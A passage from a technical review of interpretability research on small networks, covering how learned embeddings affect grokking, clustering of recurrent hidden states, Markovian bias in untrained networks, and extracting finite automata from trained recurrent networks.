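The other proposed mechanism is the coupling between the gradients of the embedding E and the next weight matrix W. If E has much larger singular values than W, then W receives larger gradients. The paper derives the ratio c between the learning rates of E and W that would balance the updates:

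$$c \propto \frac{s_E\, f_W}{s_W\, f_E}$$

Here s is the largest singular value of the matrix in the subscript, and f is how often training updates that matrix. In practice the researchers gave the embedding ten times the learning rate of the other weights, and the networks grokked faster on all four arithmetic datasets. This shows that the balance between the matrices affects learning speed, but it doesn't separate the two mechanisms, because a higher embedding learning rate compensates for both.

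### Moving a learned embedding into another network

If the slow part of learning is finding a good code for the symbols, a network that starts with such a code should generalise quickly. The method in *Let Me Grok for You*, called GrokTransfer, tests this. It first trains a small, weak network on the task and extracts its embedding. It then gives a larger target network the embedding

$$E_T = AB$$

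where A starts as the weak network's embedding and B starts at random (symbols are rows here). Training can change both matrices. For modular addition, the weak network had 4 numbers per symbol and 16 hidden units, while the target had 128 and 512. The target then generalised with almost no delay.

The embedding from a feedforward network also worked in a transformer. Training the weak feedforward network took 2.8 seconds and training the eight-layer target transformer took 71.1 seconds, compared with 392.7 seconds for training the same transformer from scratch. In a two-layer transformer, test accuracy reached 95% later than training accuracy did, by 46 epochs with GrokTransfer and 1,119 with GrokFast, which amplifies slowly changing gradients.

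Some of the gain might come from the form AB, since the results of Mehendale and Chopra imply that splitting a matrix into two factors can speed up grokking on its own. But the researchers also transferred embeddings from eight points in the weak network's training, and the target did better the more the weak network had generalised. The form was the same each time, so the content of the embedding must matter.

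They also proved a result for a simpler task, in which only the first two of many input entries matter and the label is their product. A weak network with three hidden units cannot exceed 75% accuracy, but its weights already distinguish the two relevant entries from the rest. A large network given this input layer generalises almost perfectly after one gradient step, with high probability. In their experiment, a large network of the same kind, trained normally, had overfitted by the fifth epoch and began to generalise around the eightieth.

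### Computing the right embedding in advance

Before training began, Jeong and colleagues calculated what the embedding should contain. In their main task, the networks composed two permutations of five objects. There are 120 such permutations and 14,400 pairs, and the networks trained on 40% of the pairs. All 20 networks had memorised the training pairs by step 390. They reached 95% test accuracy at a median of 64,050 steps, with individual runs ranging from 27,600 to 160,500.

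The calculation relies on representation theory, which assigns matrices to the permutations so that composing two permutations corresponds to multiplying their matrices. For five objects, 4 × 4 matrices can distinguish all 120 permutations. Each permutation has 16 matrix entries, and an embedding that contains them gives later layers what they need to compute the answer. These entries define a 16-dimensional subspace of the 120 dimensions available to each embedding coordinate. The researchers call it the right subspace. In modular addition, the same construction gives the cosine and sine of a single frequency, as in the Fourier code.

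When the researchers confined the embeddings to this subspace at every step, the median grokking step fell from 64,050 to 150. Projecting them once, before training, worked nearly as well, with the networks grokking at steps 240 to 270. Turning the initial embeddings towards a random subspace of the same size did not help.

The researchers also tried the reverse, restricting the embeddings to information that cannot solve the task. If the embeddings encode only whether a permutation is even or odd, the sixty permutations of each kind cannot be told apart, and no later layer can exceed an accuracy of 1/60 over all pairs. With this restriction on both the embeddings and the output weights, all ten networks got exactly 149 of the 8,640 test pairs right, as the researchers had calculated.

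In networks trained normally, the right subspace contained about 13% of the embedding's squared size at the start, a median of 54.5% when the networks grokked, and a median of 90.5% at the end. To test whether this movement helped cause grokking, the researchers paused runs at step 5,000 and rotated the embeddings towards the subspace. This shortened the delay in all five runs, by a median factor of 2.2.

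In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, Howe (2026) found a similar dependence on content in a small transformer. The model generalised in 22 of 30 runs when Howe imposed the task's true structure on its internal representations, but in none of 20 runs when he imposed a random grouping of the same size.

Together, these interventions are strong evidence that learning the input code determines the length of the delay on tasks of this kind. The accuracy limits are weaker evidence because they follow from counting and, as Jeong and colleagues acknowledge, don't show that the delay is a search. The theory also requires a task with the algebraic structure of a group, such as parity or modular addition, so it doesn't cover the Reber grammar.

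### Training only the embedding and output layers

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze everything between the embedding and the output layer at its random starting values. Their two-layer transformers were 1,024 units wide. In the parenthesis task, training could change about 90,000 weights, while 25.2 million stayed random. The table gives median test accuracy over ten runs.

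| Task | Embedding and output layers trained | Only embedding trained | Only output layer trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 100% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Finding the value that followed a marker | 100% | 100% | 17.7% |
| Adding two ten-digit numbers | 100% | 100% | 27.3% |
| Checking whether parentheses balance | 100% | 100% | 92.3% |

The trained embeddings for modular addition formed circles, as they do in fully trained transformers. In the marker task, the frozen attention layers still showed a pattern seen in trained networks, in which each value attends to its marker and the final query attends to the matching value.

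The random middle layers still compute, but training didn't change them. Training found input vectors for which these layers compute the right function, and an output layer that reads the result. An analyst who studied only the middle weights would see random numbers, and could mistake a property of the learned input code for an algorithm learned in those weights. Zhong and Andreas warn that inspecting weight matrices without the data a network processes may reveal little about what it has learned.

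This problem remains with one-hot inputs, because the first weight matrix acts as the embedding. An analyst of a recurrent network therefore has to study the input matrix together with the recurrent weights. A learned input code alone was less effective in a very small network, though. At a width of 16, the partly frozen transformers reached 1.3% on modular addition, while fully trained ones reached 97.2%.

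On some tasks, training the input layer also couldn't replace training the others. When transformers of width 128 were trained to memorise 262,144 random associations, full training achieved 80.5%, while training only the embedding and output layers achieved 4.5%. The partly frozen networks had fewer trainable weights, but they also stored less per trainable weight, at 0.41 bits compared with 2.88 for the fully trained networks.

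### Frozen random vectors

Fixed random vectors and one-hot vectors both stay constant during training, but they differ in how an error on one symbol affects the others. Random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular but still overlap slightly. When training leaves the embedding E fixed, the term $G E^\top E$ from the earlier gradient equations remains, so an error on one symbol also changes the columns of all symbols whose vectors overlap with its own. This doesn't happen with one-hot vectors, because they don't overlap.

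If each symbol is a random vector of length 1 with d entries, the dot product of two symbols typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.09 for d = 128. With 113 symbols, the squared dot products between one symbol and all the others still add up to about 0.88, compared with 1 for the symbol with itself. If there are more symbols than entries, the vectors cannot all be perpendicular, and the table's rank is at most d.

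In *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, Salah and Yevick (2025) trained feedforward networks on addition modulo 53. With trainable embeddings, regular bands appeared in the similarities between symbols from about epoch 300, and test accuracy began to rise around epoch 450. With frozen random embeddings, the similarities stayed unstructured and the networks did not grok. Networks with one-hot inputs do grok in both *Let Me Grok for You* and the experiments of Mehendale and Chopra, even though one-hot vectors are also frozen and unstructured. Salah and Yevick did not test one-hot inputs, so their result doesn't show whether overlaps between the random embeddings, a limited width or something else prevented grokking.

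For pure memorisation, the choice of input vectors seems to matter little. In the blog post *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization*, a small feedforward network learns a table of random bits, one for each pair of symbols. Random input vectors performed almost identically to vectors optimised to be as perpendicular as possible, and one-hot vectors performed similarly. With random vectors, the network could store about two bits per weight. Trained embeddings "behaved a bit differently", but the post gives no figures for them. A random table has no regularities, so a network gains nothing from giving related symbols similar codes.

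How much a random code lowers accuracy may also depend on the amount of training data. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) trained new decoders on top of frozen encoders, which are larger than an embedding layer. With 1,000 training integers, a decoder reached 96% accuracy on a trained encoder and 27% on a random one. With a large training set, decoders on both kinds of encoder reached the same final accuracy.

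Random vectors have an advantage over one-hot vectors when new symbols appear after training. In a one-hot network, the column for an unseen symbol never receives a gradient, so it contains no information about the task. A new random vector passes through weights that training has already shaped. In *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020) use a mathematical argument of this kind to explain why networks with one-hot inputs fail to recognise equality between symbols they have never seen. Their networks succeeded with random or pretrained vectors.

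### What is known about recurrent networks

The closest available evidence on recurrent networks comes from one of Geiger and colleagues' tasks. Their network learned sequences of the form ABA and then, given a new symbol, had to produce a different symbol and repeat the first. In 1999, Marcus and colleagues had argued that a broad class of recurrent networks could not learn such a rule in general. Geiger and colleagues attribute the failure to the input code, since their network succeeded with random and pretrained vectors. But they ruled out one-hot inputs with a mathematical argument and did not train a matching network on them. The result also concerns unseen symbols, which don't occur in most toy tasks with a small fixed vocabulary.

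Other studies of recurrent networks don't vary the input encoding. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019) compares simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs, all with one-hot inputs. *Can recurrent neural networks learn process model structure?* (2022) feeds one-hot vectors to an LSTM and remarks that small vocabularies don't strictly need embeddings, but doesn't test this. Zhong and Andreas included LSTMs for comparison but trained all their weights, so their results don't show what an LSTM with frozen recurrent weights could do. Comparing results across papers is also difficult because, as Lipton and colleagues noted in 2015, many papers don't specify how they represent single-character inputs.

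A direct test would take little compute. A researcher could initialise a GRU with an embedding, multiply the embedding into the input matrices to get a second GRU that takes one-hot inputs, and train both on the same batches. The two networks would compute the same function at the start, so any later difference would come from how training updates the input layer.

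## Looking for clusters in hidden states

One simple way to study a trained recurrent network is to record its hidden state after every symbol and see which states lie close together. Researchers often use hierarchical clustering, which starts with each state as its own group and repeatedly joins the two closest groups to form a tree. They can then compare the tree's branches with categories that matter for the task, such as nouns and verbs. Two early studies applied this method to networks with one-hot inputs and found branches that closely matched such categories. Later work also found clusters in untrained networks, so the two studies' results need careful interpretation.

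### Word classes from word order

Elman's experiment used 29 nouns and verbs. A program filled templates such as "human noun, destroying verb, fragile noun" to produce 10,000 sentences of two or three words, including "woman smash plate" and "cat move". Elman joined the sentences into a stream of about 27,500 words without marking where each one ended. Each word was a one-hot vector with 31 entries, two of which he kept in reserve. A network with 150 hidden units went through the stream six times, predicting the next word at each step.

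The program chose words at random, so no predictor could get every word right. Elman therefore counted how often each word followed each partial sentence in the training data, and compared these frequencies with the network's outputs. The average cosine between the two was 0.916, where 1 means the proportions match exactly.

He then froze the weights, ran the stream through the network again and averaged the hidden states for each word. Clustering the 29 averages gave a tree with one main branch for nouns and one for verbs. The verbs split into those that need an object, those that never take one and those that can appear with or without one. The nouns split into animate and inanimate, the animate nouns into humans and animals, and the animals into large and small. Breakable things and edible things formed separate groups among the inanimate nouns.

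One-hot inputs build in no similarity between words, so Elman correctly reasoned that the classes in his tree had to come from word order. But this doesn't show that the network had to learn anything for the classes to appear.

### States of the Reber grammar

Cleeremans and colleagues had a more exact standard for comparison, because the states of the Reber grammar are known. They trained their network with three hidden units on 60,000 random strings of 3 to 30 letters. In testing, they counted a letter as predicted if its output was above 0.3, and a string as accepted if the network predicted every letter in it.

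Of 70,000 strings of random letters, the network accepted exactly the 0.3% that happened to be legal. It also accepted all of 20,000 strings generated from the grammar. In legal strings of more than 100 letters, it predicted all the permitted letters and no others at every step.

The hidden states clustered by grammar state, regardless of the letter the network had just read. For example, strings ending in VV, PS and XS all lead to the final state, where only E can follow, and their hidden states formed one cluster. Within each cluster, smaller branches still reflected the path that had led there, which a finite automaton does not record.

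The match depended on the network being so small. In *Graded State Machines* (1991), Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland report that a network with 15 hidden units reached the same accuracy after only 20,000 strings, but in its tree only states 5 and 6 (in the numbering of the earlier table) had a single cluster each. The hidden states for grammar states 2, 3 and 4 were split by the letter that had led there. They call the close match in the three-unit network "rather the exception than the rule" because, they say, three units have no room for information that the predictions don't need.

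Three units could also be too few. States 2 and 4 allow the same next letters, S and X, and some three-unit networks gave them almost identical hidden states. Those networks then couldn't distinguish the first X in a string from the second, although different letters can follow each. A network can behave perfectly without having one cluster per state, which complicates methods that extract an automaton from clusters.

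### How clusters form without training

Suppose a network has one hidden unit, no squashing function and two symbols, A and B. Its update is

$$h' = \frac{h}{3} + c, \qquad c = 0 \text{ for A}, \quad c = \tfrac{2}{3} \text{ for B}$$

With one-hot inputs, c is the current symbol's entry in the input matrix, here (0, 2/3). These weights are arbitrary and no training has taken place. If h starts between 0 and 1, it stays there. After an A, it is between 0 and 1/3, and after a B it is between 2/3 and 1. No state can fall in the gap between these ranges, so the states form two clusters, and the letter before last splits each cluster again:

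| Last two letters | Range of h |
|---|---|
| AA | 0 to 1/9 |
| BA | 2/9 to 1/3 |
| AB | 2/3 to 7/9 |
| BB | 8/9 to 1 |

The same thing happens with the third-last letter, and so on. Each step shrinks the difference between two states to a third of its size, so two strings with the same last n letters end up at most $1/3^n$ apart, whatever letters came before. A clustering program would find a hierarchy in these states even though the network has learned nothing.

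Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén, in *Markovian bias of neural-based architectures with feedback connections*, prove a general version. Suppose that reading any symbol shrinks the distance between two hidden states to at most C times its previous value, with C below 1. Let u and v be any two beginnings, and s an ending of n symbols that both strings share. Then

$$\|h_{us} - h_{vs}\| \le C^n D$$

where D is the largest possible distance between two hidden states. Simple recurrent networks usually meet this condition before training, because researchers start them with small random weights. The logistic function, for instance, has a slope of at most 1/4, so each step shrinks distances as long as the recurrent matrix $W_h$ stretches every vector by a factor of less than 4.

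This is called Markovian bias, after Markov models, which predict the next symbol from the last few. It doesn't depend on one-hot inputs, since any fixed set of input vectors gives one update rule per symbol. One-hot inputs rule out similar input codes as the source of a cluster, but the cluster could still come from shared recent symbols.

### What survives of the Reber clusters

Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, applied this objection to the Reber experiment. He gave a network with two hidden units random weights, ran all legal strings of up to eight letters through it and clustered the hidden states. The hidden states grouped by the most recent letters. He also pointed out that the last two letters of a Reber string always determine the grammar state. For example, VV, PS and XS lead only to state 6, while TX, SX and VP lead only to state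 4. An untrained network that separates strings by their last two letters has therefore already separated the grammar states. Kolen concluded that the clusters credited to training did not depend on it.

The objection explains why clusters exist and why the grammar state can be read from them, but not why particular strings share a cluster. In Kolen's tree, strings ending in XS and strings ending in VV are on separate branches, one for S and one for V. In the trained three-unit network, they are in the same cluster. Grouping by the latest letter would separate them, but they require the same prediction, so training probably brought them together. This comparison uses only one tree from each of two networks of different sizes, but Kolen mentions that a tree the original researchers made in 1988, before training, was also grouped by the latest letter.

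The network with 15 hidden units gives less evidence of clustering by state rather than by last letter. Only the cluster for state 6 brings together strings that end in different letters. Every string that reaches state 5 ends in V, so a single cluster for that state could reflect the last letter alone.

Another of the original experiments gives better evidence of learning. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues trained a network with 15 hidden units on 21 legal strings, none longer than eight letters. Either P or V can follow TSSXXV, but only V can follow TSSSXXV, because the longer ending would exceed the eight-letter limit. The network gave P and V outputs of 0.54 and 0.48 after the shorter string, and 0.02 and 0.97 after the longer one. The two strings share their last five letters, so the Markovian bias would place their states close together. Training had to preserve or amplify a small difference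 from early in the string. After 100 passes through the training data, the network still gave nearly the same hidden state to an S early in a string and an S at its end, and it learned to use more distant letters only later.

### What survives of the word classes

Elman gives the objection to his tree in a footnote of his paper. Tony Plate had warned him that averaging a word's hidden states over its contexts could produce word classes even without learning. Words of the same class tend to follow the same kinds of words, and each hidden state contains a trace of the preceding word, so the averages for two nouns contain similar traces.

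For example, a sequence alternates between nouns and verbs, with each word chosen at random from two nouns or two verbs. An untrained network stores the current word's one-hot vector in four hidden units and one third of the previous word's vector in another four. The average state for each noun then consists of the noun's own vector and one third of the average verb vector. The averages for the two nouns are √2 ≈ 1.414 apart, as are those for the two verbs, while the averages for a noun and a verb are √(2 + 1/9) ≈ 1.453 apart. A clustering program would therefore group the nouns together and the verbs together.

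Plate suggested clustering individual occurrences instead of averages, and Elman did this for the whole stream. Every occurrence fell on its own word's branch, and the upper part of the tree stayed the same. This shows that the clusters weren't just an artefact of averaging, but shared contexts could still have influenced them. In the example, two occurrences of the same noun are at most 0.47 apart. Occurrences of different nouns are 1.414 apart if they follow the same verb and 1.491 if they don't, while a noun and a verb are always 1.491 apart. If the program joins groups by their average distance, the occurrences group first by word and then by class, even without any learning.

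Elman's test with a new word has a similar weakness. He replaced "man" with "zog", whose input vector the network had never received, and ran the new sentences through the network without further training. In the resulting tree, "zog" took the place of "man". If its vector used one of the reserve entries, training had never updated the weights from that entry, so they held no information about the word. In that case, the position of "zog" must have come from the words before it.

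But preceding words cannot explain every branch. In Elman's templates, intransitive verbs such as "sleep" and perception verbs such as "smell" both follow only human nouns. They differ in what comes next, since a perception verb takes an object and an intransitive verb ends the sentence. An untrained network has not learned what usually comes next, so it could separate these groups only by chance. In the trained network's tree, the intransitive verbs form their own group. This is good evidence that training shaped that part of the tree, whereas the broad split between nouns and verbs could have arisen without training. Running the same sentences through an untrained copy of the network would show how much of that split was learned.

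### The untrained network as a baseline

In *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková turn this comparison into a standard control. They run the training sequence through a network that still has its random starting weights and divide the hidden states into clusters. For each cluster, they count how often each symbol comes next in that sequence and use these frequencies to predict a new sequence, without changing the network's weights. Repeating this with the trained network shows how much training has improved the hidden states for prediction.

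They tested this with networks that had one-hot inputs and 16 hidden units, on two sequences that each used an alphabet of four symbols. One sequence recorded changes in the intensity of a chaotic laser. The other consisted of strings with nested pairs, in which every 1 needs a matching 3 and every 2 a matching 4, as in 122443. They also fitted a Markov model that looks further back in some contexts than in others. The scores measure average surprise at the next symbol, with 0 for perfect prediction and 1 for uniform guessing.

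| Predictor | Laser | Nested pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Markov model with variable memory | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Clusters from the untrained network | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Clusters from the trained network | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Outputs of the trained network | 0.14 | 0.52 |

On the laser data, the untrained network's clusters achieved almost all of the improvement over guessing. Someone who saw only the trained network's score might have given training far too much credit. On the nested pairs, training made a large difference and brought the score close to the best possible value, which Tiňo and colleagues calculated as 0.477. This fits the theory, because a Markov model has limited memory and cannot match pairs that are arbitrarily far apart.

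The strength of the evidence from a cluster therefore depends on the task. The Reber grammar is a weak test because the last two letters are enough to identify the state. Running parity is a much stronger test because no fixed number of recent letters determines it. For example, if A stands for 0 and B for 1, AAAB has an odd number of 1s and BAAB has an even number. The two strings need opposite answers, but they share their last three letters, so the one-unit example places them less than 1/27 apart. If a trained network separates odd from even strings of every length, recency cannot explain the separation.

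### Single units in networks trained on text

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, kept the one-hot inputs but replaced the artificial task with real text. They trained networks to predict the next character in either *War and Peace*, whose text uses 87 distinct characters, or the source code of the Linux operating system, which uses 101. They looked at individual entries of an LSTM's internal state, which they call cells, rather than clustering whole hidden states.

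Some cells followed recognisable features of the text. One started each line at a high value and decayed until the next line break, so it acted as a measure of line length. Others switched on inside quotation marks, comments or the brackets after an "if", and one grew stronger as the code became more indented.

The bias of untrained networks can't easily explain the quotation cell, which stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters. With the small starting weights in this study, an LSTM's forget gates begin near 0.5, so an untrained cell loses about half of its content at every step. Training sent error signals back through at most 100 characters, and Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the cell learned from shorter quotations and then generalised to longer ones.

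They also compared their networks with a model that uses only the last 20 characters, which serves much the same purpose as the Markov baseline. The best recurrent network had a lower prediction loss on both texts, at 1.077 against 1.195 for *War and Peace* and 0.84 against 0.889 for the Linux code. The LSTM's advantage was largest on characters that depend on distant context, such as closing brackets. This is evidence that the networks used long-range information, but not that they used these particular cells to do so. The published cells are also selected examples, so they don't show how much of the internal state can be interpreted this way. Nobody knows the full rule behind a novel, so there is no list of correct states to compare the cells with, unlike for the Reber grammar.

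### Recurring chunks

Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability*, looked for patterns that span several steps. They trained small recurrent networks to predict sequences in which a "word" such as ABCD recurred among either Es or random letters. Their method clusters the values of each hidden unit separately and replaces each value with its cluster number, so each hidden state becomes a short string of numbers. It then repeatedly merges strings that often occur next to each other into longer sequences, called chunks.

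The hidden states followed a recognisable path whenever ABCD appeared, and a lookup table recovered the input letters from the states with perfect accuracy on test data. Neither result is much evidence of learning. A network with the Markovian bias also passes through similar states whenever it reads the same letters, and the latest letter is the easiest thing to recover from its state.

Their comparison with an untrained network is more informative. They used a sequence of Es with the words AB, ABCD and CDAB mixed in, and found more chunks in the trained network than in the untrained one. They interpret the extra chunks as states that distinguish the same letters in different contexts, such as AB on its own and AB at the start of ABCD. But if only Es came before, the hidden state just after the B cannot distinguish these two cases, because the network has read the same letters in both and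 its hidden state cannot reflect letters still to come. The AB at the end of CDAB is different, because the network has already read C and D. Training could have increased the resulting difference in hidden states, which would account for some of the extra chunks.

Wu and colleagues also overwrote hidden states with those from other points in the sequence, and the small network's predictions changed as expected. They then applied the approach to LLaMA-3, a transformer language model with 8 billion parameters. For a word such as "cheese", they averaged the model's activations over many occurrences and kept only the units whose values stayed close to the average. They could use the resulting patterns to identify new occurrences of the word with few errors, more reliably in early layers than in later ones. Averaging hides differences between occurrences, and the researchers suggest that these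 differences are larger in later layers because those layers process the word's context more.

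## Extracting a state machine and comparing it with the task

A clustering tree shows which hidden states lie close together but leaves out how the network moves between them. With those moves added, the clusters become a finite automaton, which a researcher can compare with the rule of the task state by state. A finite alphabet makes this possible. Each symbol reaches the hidden units as one fixed vector, so every symbol s has a single update function,

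$$h_t = F_s(h_{t-1})$$

and each hidden state has exactly one transition per symbol. Short strings are also few enough to list. For example, there are only 2,046 binary strings of one to ten symbols. A network that reads real numbers, like the ones that look for the second-largest, has infinitely many possible transitions from every state. An embedding would work as well as one-hot vectors here.

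### From a tree to two states

*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) extracts a state machine from a network trained on running parity. The procedure records the starting hidden state, then the states after 0 and 1, then those after 00, 01, 10 and 11, and so on. Each recorded state gets an output from the readout and one arrow per symbol to the state that follows. If no two strings share a state, the result is a tree that doubles in width with every symbol and only lists the network's output for each string.

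The tree can become an automaton when branches meet. The next hidden state depends only on the current one and the next symbol, so if two strings lead to the same hidden state, the network responds identically to whatever follows. The two strings can therefore count as one state of the automaton. Hidden states in a trained network are rarely exactly equal, so van Rossem and Saxe treat two as the same if the distance between them is less than 1% of the standard deviation of the hidden states.

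Suppose that the vectors after 0, 00 and 11 coincide (call this state E), and that those after 1, 01 and 10 also coincide (state O). The starting vector differs from both. Every arrow now leads to a state already on the list, so the tree has closed into three states:

| State | Output | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | E | O |
| E | 0 | E | O |
| O | 1 | O | E |

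Start and E are different vectors with the same role. Hopcroft's algorithm, a standard method for reducing an automaton to the fewest possible states, merges such duplicates. It first groups the states by output, which gives {Start, E} and {O}. It then splits any group whose members go to different groups on the same symbol. Start and E both stay in their group on a 0 and go to O on a 1, so neither group splits, and the result is the two-state parity automaton.

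Comparing the extracted automaton with the task's automaton covers strings of every length, which no finite list of test strings can do. The result applies to the network only if the hidden-state vectors that the researcher merged into each state behave alike.

### Dividing the hidden space into boxes

Early methods merged states by cutting the hidden space into boxes. Giles, Miller and colleagues (1992), in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked with networks whose weights multiply the product of a hidden unit and an input unit:

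$$S_i^{t+1} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j,k} W_{ijk}\, S_j^t\, I_k^t\Big)$$

In a second-order network with one-hot input, only the current symbol's term in the sum over input units is nonzero, so each symbol selects its own recurrent matrix, whereas in a simple recurrent network it only selects a column of input weights to add before the nonlinearity. Giles and colleagues report that simple networks gave the same automata in preliminary tests, but took longer to train and converged less often.

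The method divides each hidden unit's range into q equal intervals, which gives $q^N$ boxes for N units. Starting from the box that contains the initial state, it follows every symbol, counts each newly reached box as a state, and minimises the resulting automaton. In a companion paper, *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, the group tested this on a random ten-state automaton that they had not looked at. They trained four networks with 6 or 10 hidden units on its first 1,000 strings, and three converged. Most values of q gave a different automaton each time, usually with more than 100 states. One ten-state automaton appeared repeatedly, for q = 2 in a ten-unit network and for q = 2, 3 and 4 in the six-unit network. The researchers correctly guessed that this was the hidden automaton.

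The networks still misclassified some of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, usually fewer than 1%, while the extracted automaton made no errors. The automaton therefore succeeds at inferring the grammar but doesn't fully explain the network, because it leaves out whatever causes the errors. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, traced declining accuracy on long strings to unstable representations of the automaton's states. Das and Mozer treated the deviations as noise around a finite set of correct states and built a network that learns to remove this noise during training.

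*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) includes this early work in the history of mechanistic interpretability and compares it with the recent search for circuits in large language models. But dividing the state space into boxes doesn't scale to large networks. Even with q = 2, a network with 50 hidden units has $2^{50}$ boxes, about a thousand trillion.

### Kolen's objection

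A more basic problem is that the researcher chooses the boxes. *Fool's Gold* (Kolen, 1993) argued that the extracted automaton may reflect this choice more than the network. In automata theory, two states are the same only if they produce the same outputs for every sequence of future inputs. Two hidden states in the same box may not meet this condition, however small the box.

His example is a network with three tanh units that outputs A or B depending on the sign of the first unit. He started it from a thousand points within 0.01 of each other, all of which gave the output A. After seven steps the points lay on both sides of the boundary between A and B, and after fifty they had spread over the whole region in which the network's activity stays. An extraction method that put the thousand points in one box would treat them as a single state that leads to different outputs, so the network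 would look random even though it is deterministic. With smaller boxes, the points in a box would still separate, but after more steps.

Kolen's other example is a dot on a spinning wheel. An observer checks at regular intervals whether the dot is to the right or left of a line and writes down r or l. Each turn gives a run of r's and then a run of l's, and the lengths of the two runs differ by at most one. A machine that recognises the sequences from wheels of all speeds has to match the number of l's to the number of r's, which a finite automaton cannot do for runs of unlimited length. If the observer divides the circle into three regions, the wheel moves in the same way, but there are now three matching runs, and describing them takes a still more powerful class of grammar.

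The first example depends on the network amplifying small differences. If each step pulls the states within a box closer together, they never separate and the extracted transitions can be reliable. The wheel example is a weaker objection for networks that accept or reject strings, because their readout determines which outputs count as different, though the researcher still chooses how to group the internal states. Kolen accepts extraction when the automaton is the goal and the network can be thrown away afterwards.

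### Using counterexamples to find the states

The method in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) removes most of this choice. It uses L*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm, which builds an automaton from two kinds of query. A membership query returns whether the network accepts a given string. An equivalence query returns whether a proposed automaton matches the network and, if not, a string on which they differ.

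For parity, where strings with an odd number of 1s are accepted, L* proposes the correct two-state automaton on its first attempt, after five membership queries. The network rejects the empty string and 0 but accepts 1, so L* adds a second state for 1. The network then accepts 10 and rejects 11, which determines the two transitions from that state.

Equivalence queries are hard to answer because a network takes strings of any length, and nobody can test them all. Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer by building a second automaton from regions of the hidden space, beginning with a single region. They run the two automata in parallel and look for two strings that fall in the same region but lead to different states in the L* automaton. Some continuation must then make the automata disagree about at least one of these strings, and the network's classification of the extended string shows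 which automaton is wrong. If it is the L* automaton, the extended string becomes a counterexample; otherwise, a classifier splits the region in two.

Every state in the final automaton therefore corresponds to a difference in how the network classifies actual strings. This is close to the definition of a state that Kolen asked for. Jacobsson, Frank and Federici's *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing* describes a related algorithm that divides the hidden space according to the network's behaviour.

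The query method also scales better. Weiss and colleagues trained two-layer GRUs with one-hot inputs and hidden sizes of 50 to 500 on random ten-state automata with three symbols. Within 30 seconds, the query method extracted automata that agreed with the networks on at least 99.8% of random strings on average, even at length 1,000. On the same networks, the box method with q = 2 produced no complete automaton in 1,000 seconds, and its partial automata often had more than 60,000 states. In a larger set of 54 GRUs and LSTMs, the query method extracted an automaton for exactly the target language from 36 networks.

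The extraction method also found errors that ordinary testing had missed. An LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses was correct on all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds.

This answers Kolen only in part. The two automata can agree with each other and both be wrong about the network, and in one LSTM run the method stopped at a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly. The result is also always a finite automaton, whatever the network does. For balanced parentheses, which no finite automaton can recognise at unlimited depth, each counterexample produced a larger automaton that was correct one level deeper. *Representation Beyond Finite States*, by Wiles, Blair and Bodén, describes recurrent networks that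 generalise on such languages in ways no finite automaton can. L* also defines its states by the network's outputs, so the automaton doesn't show how the hidden units store those states. For example, parity networks with the same behaviour can use different circuits.

### How training merges states

These methods find an automaton in a trained network but don't explain how training produced it. Training on strings of up to ten symbols doesn't penalise errors on longer strings, so a network could fit the training set perfectly with a tree that has a separate state for each prefix.

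Van Rossem and Saxe studied how this changes during training. Their network had 100 ReLU units and used one-hot inputs and outputs. They trained it on all binary strings of up to ten symbols, without momentum or regularisation, and it solved parity on strings of up to 10,000 symbols.

They extracted an automaton after every pass through the training data. Because the initial weights were small, the automaton had few distinct states at first. It then grew into a complete tree that fitted the training data. When the training loss reached zero, states began to merge until the automaton was finite. At that point the error fell suddenly on strings of all lengths. Giles and colleagues had seen a similar rise and fall in the number of states in 1991, while extracting automata from a network with four hidden units during training.

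Van Rossem and Saxe use the fact that a network's output changes smoothly with its hidden state to explain why training can merge hidden states. Suppose two strings need the same answer, and the network already answers correctly after one of them. Moving the other string's hidden state towards that string's hidden state then also improves its answer, so gradient descent can pull the two states together.

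To make this precise, they consider two strings whose hidden states start a small distance $d_0$ apart, and the N continuations that follow both strings in the training data. They treat the two hidden states, and the functions that turn them into later outputs, as free to change independently, and approximate those functions as linear near the two states. For squared error, the distance d at the end of training is then

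$$d^2 = \frac{A}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{A^2}{4} + B^2}$$

with

$$A = d_0^2 - \frac{N\tau_y}{\tau_h}\,\frac{e_0^2}{d_0^2}, \qquad B^2 = \frac{N\tau_y}{\tau_h}\,D^2$$

Here $e_0^2$ is the initial mean squared difference between the network's outputs after the two strings, and $D^2$ is the same measure for the target outputs. The hidden states learn at rate $1/\tau_h$ and the output functions at rate $1/\tau_y$. The two states merge when B = 0 and A is negative.

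B is zero only if the two strings require the same output after every shared continuation. This is the definition of a state from automata theory, restricted to the continuations in the training data. The condition on A depends on the initial weights. If each step initially shrinks distances by an average factor G, it becomes roughly

$$C < N\, G^{\,n-m}$$

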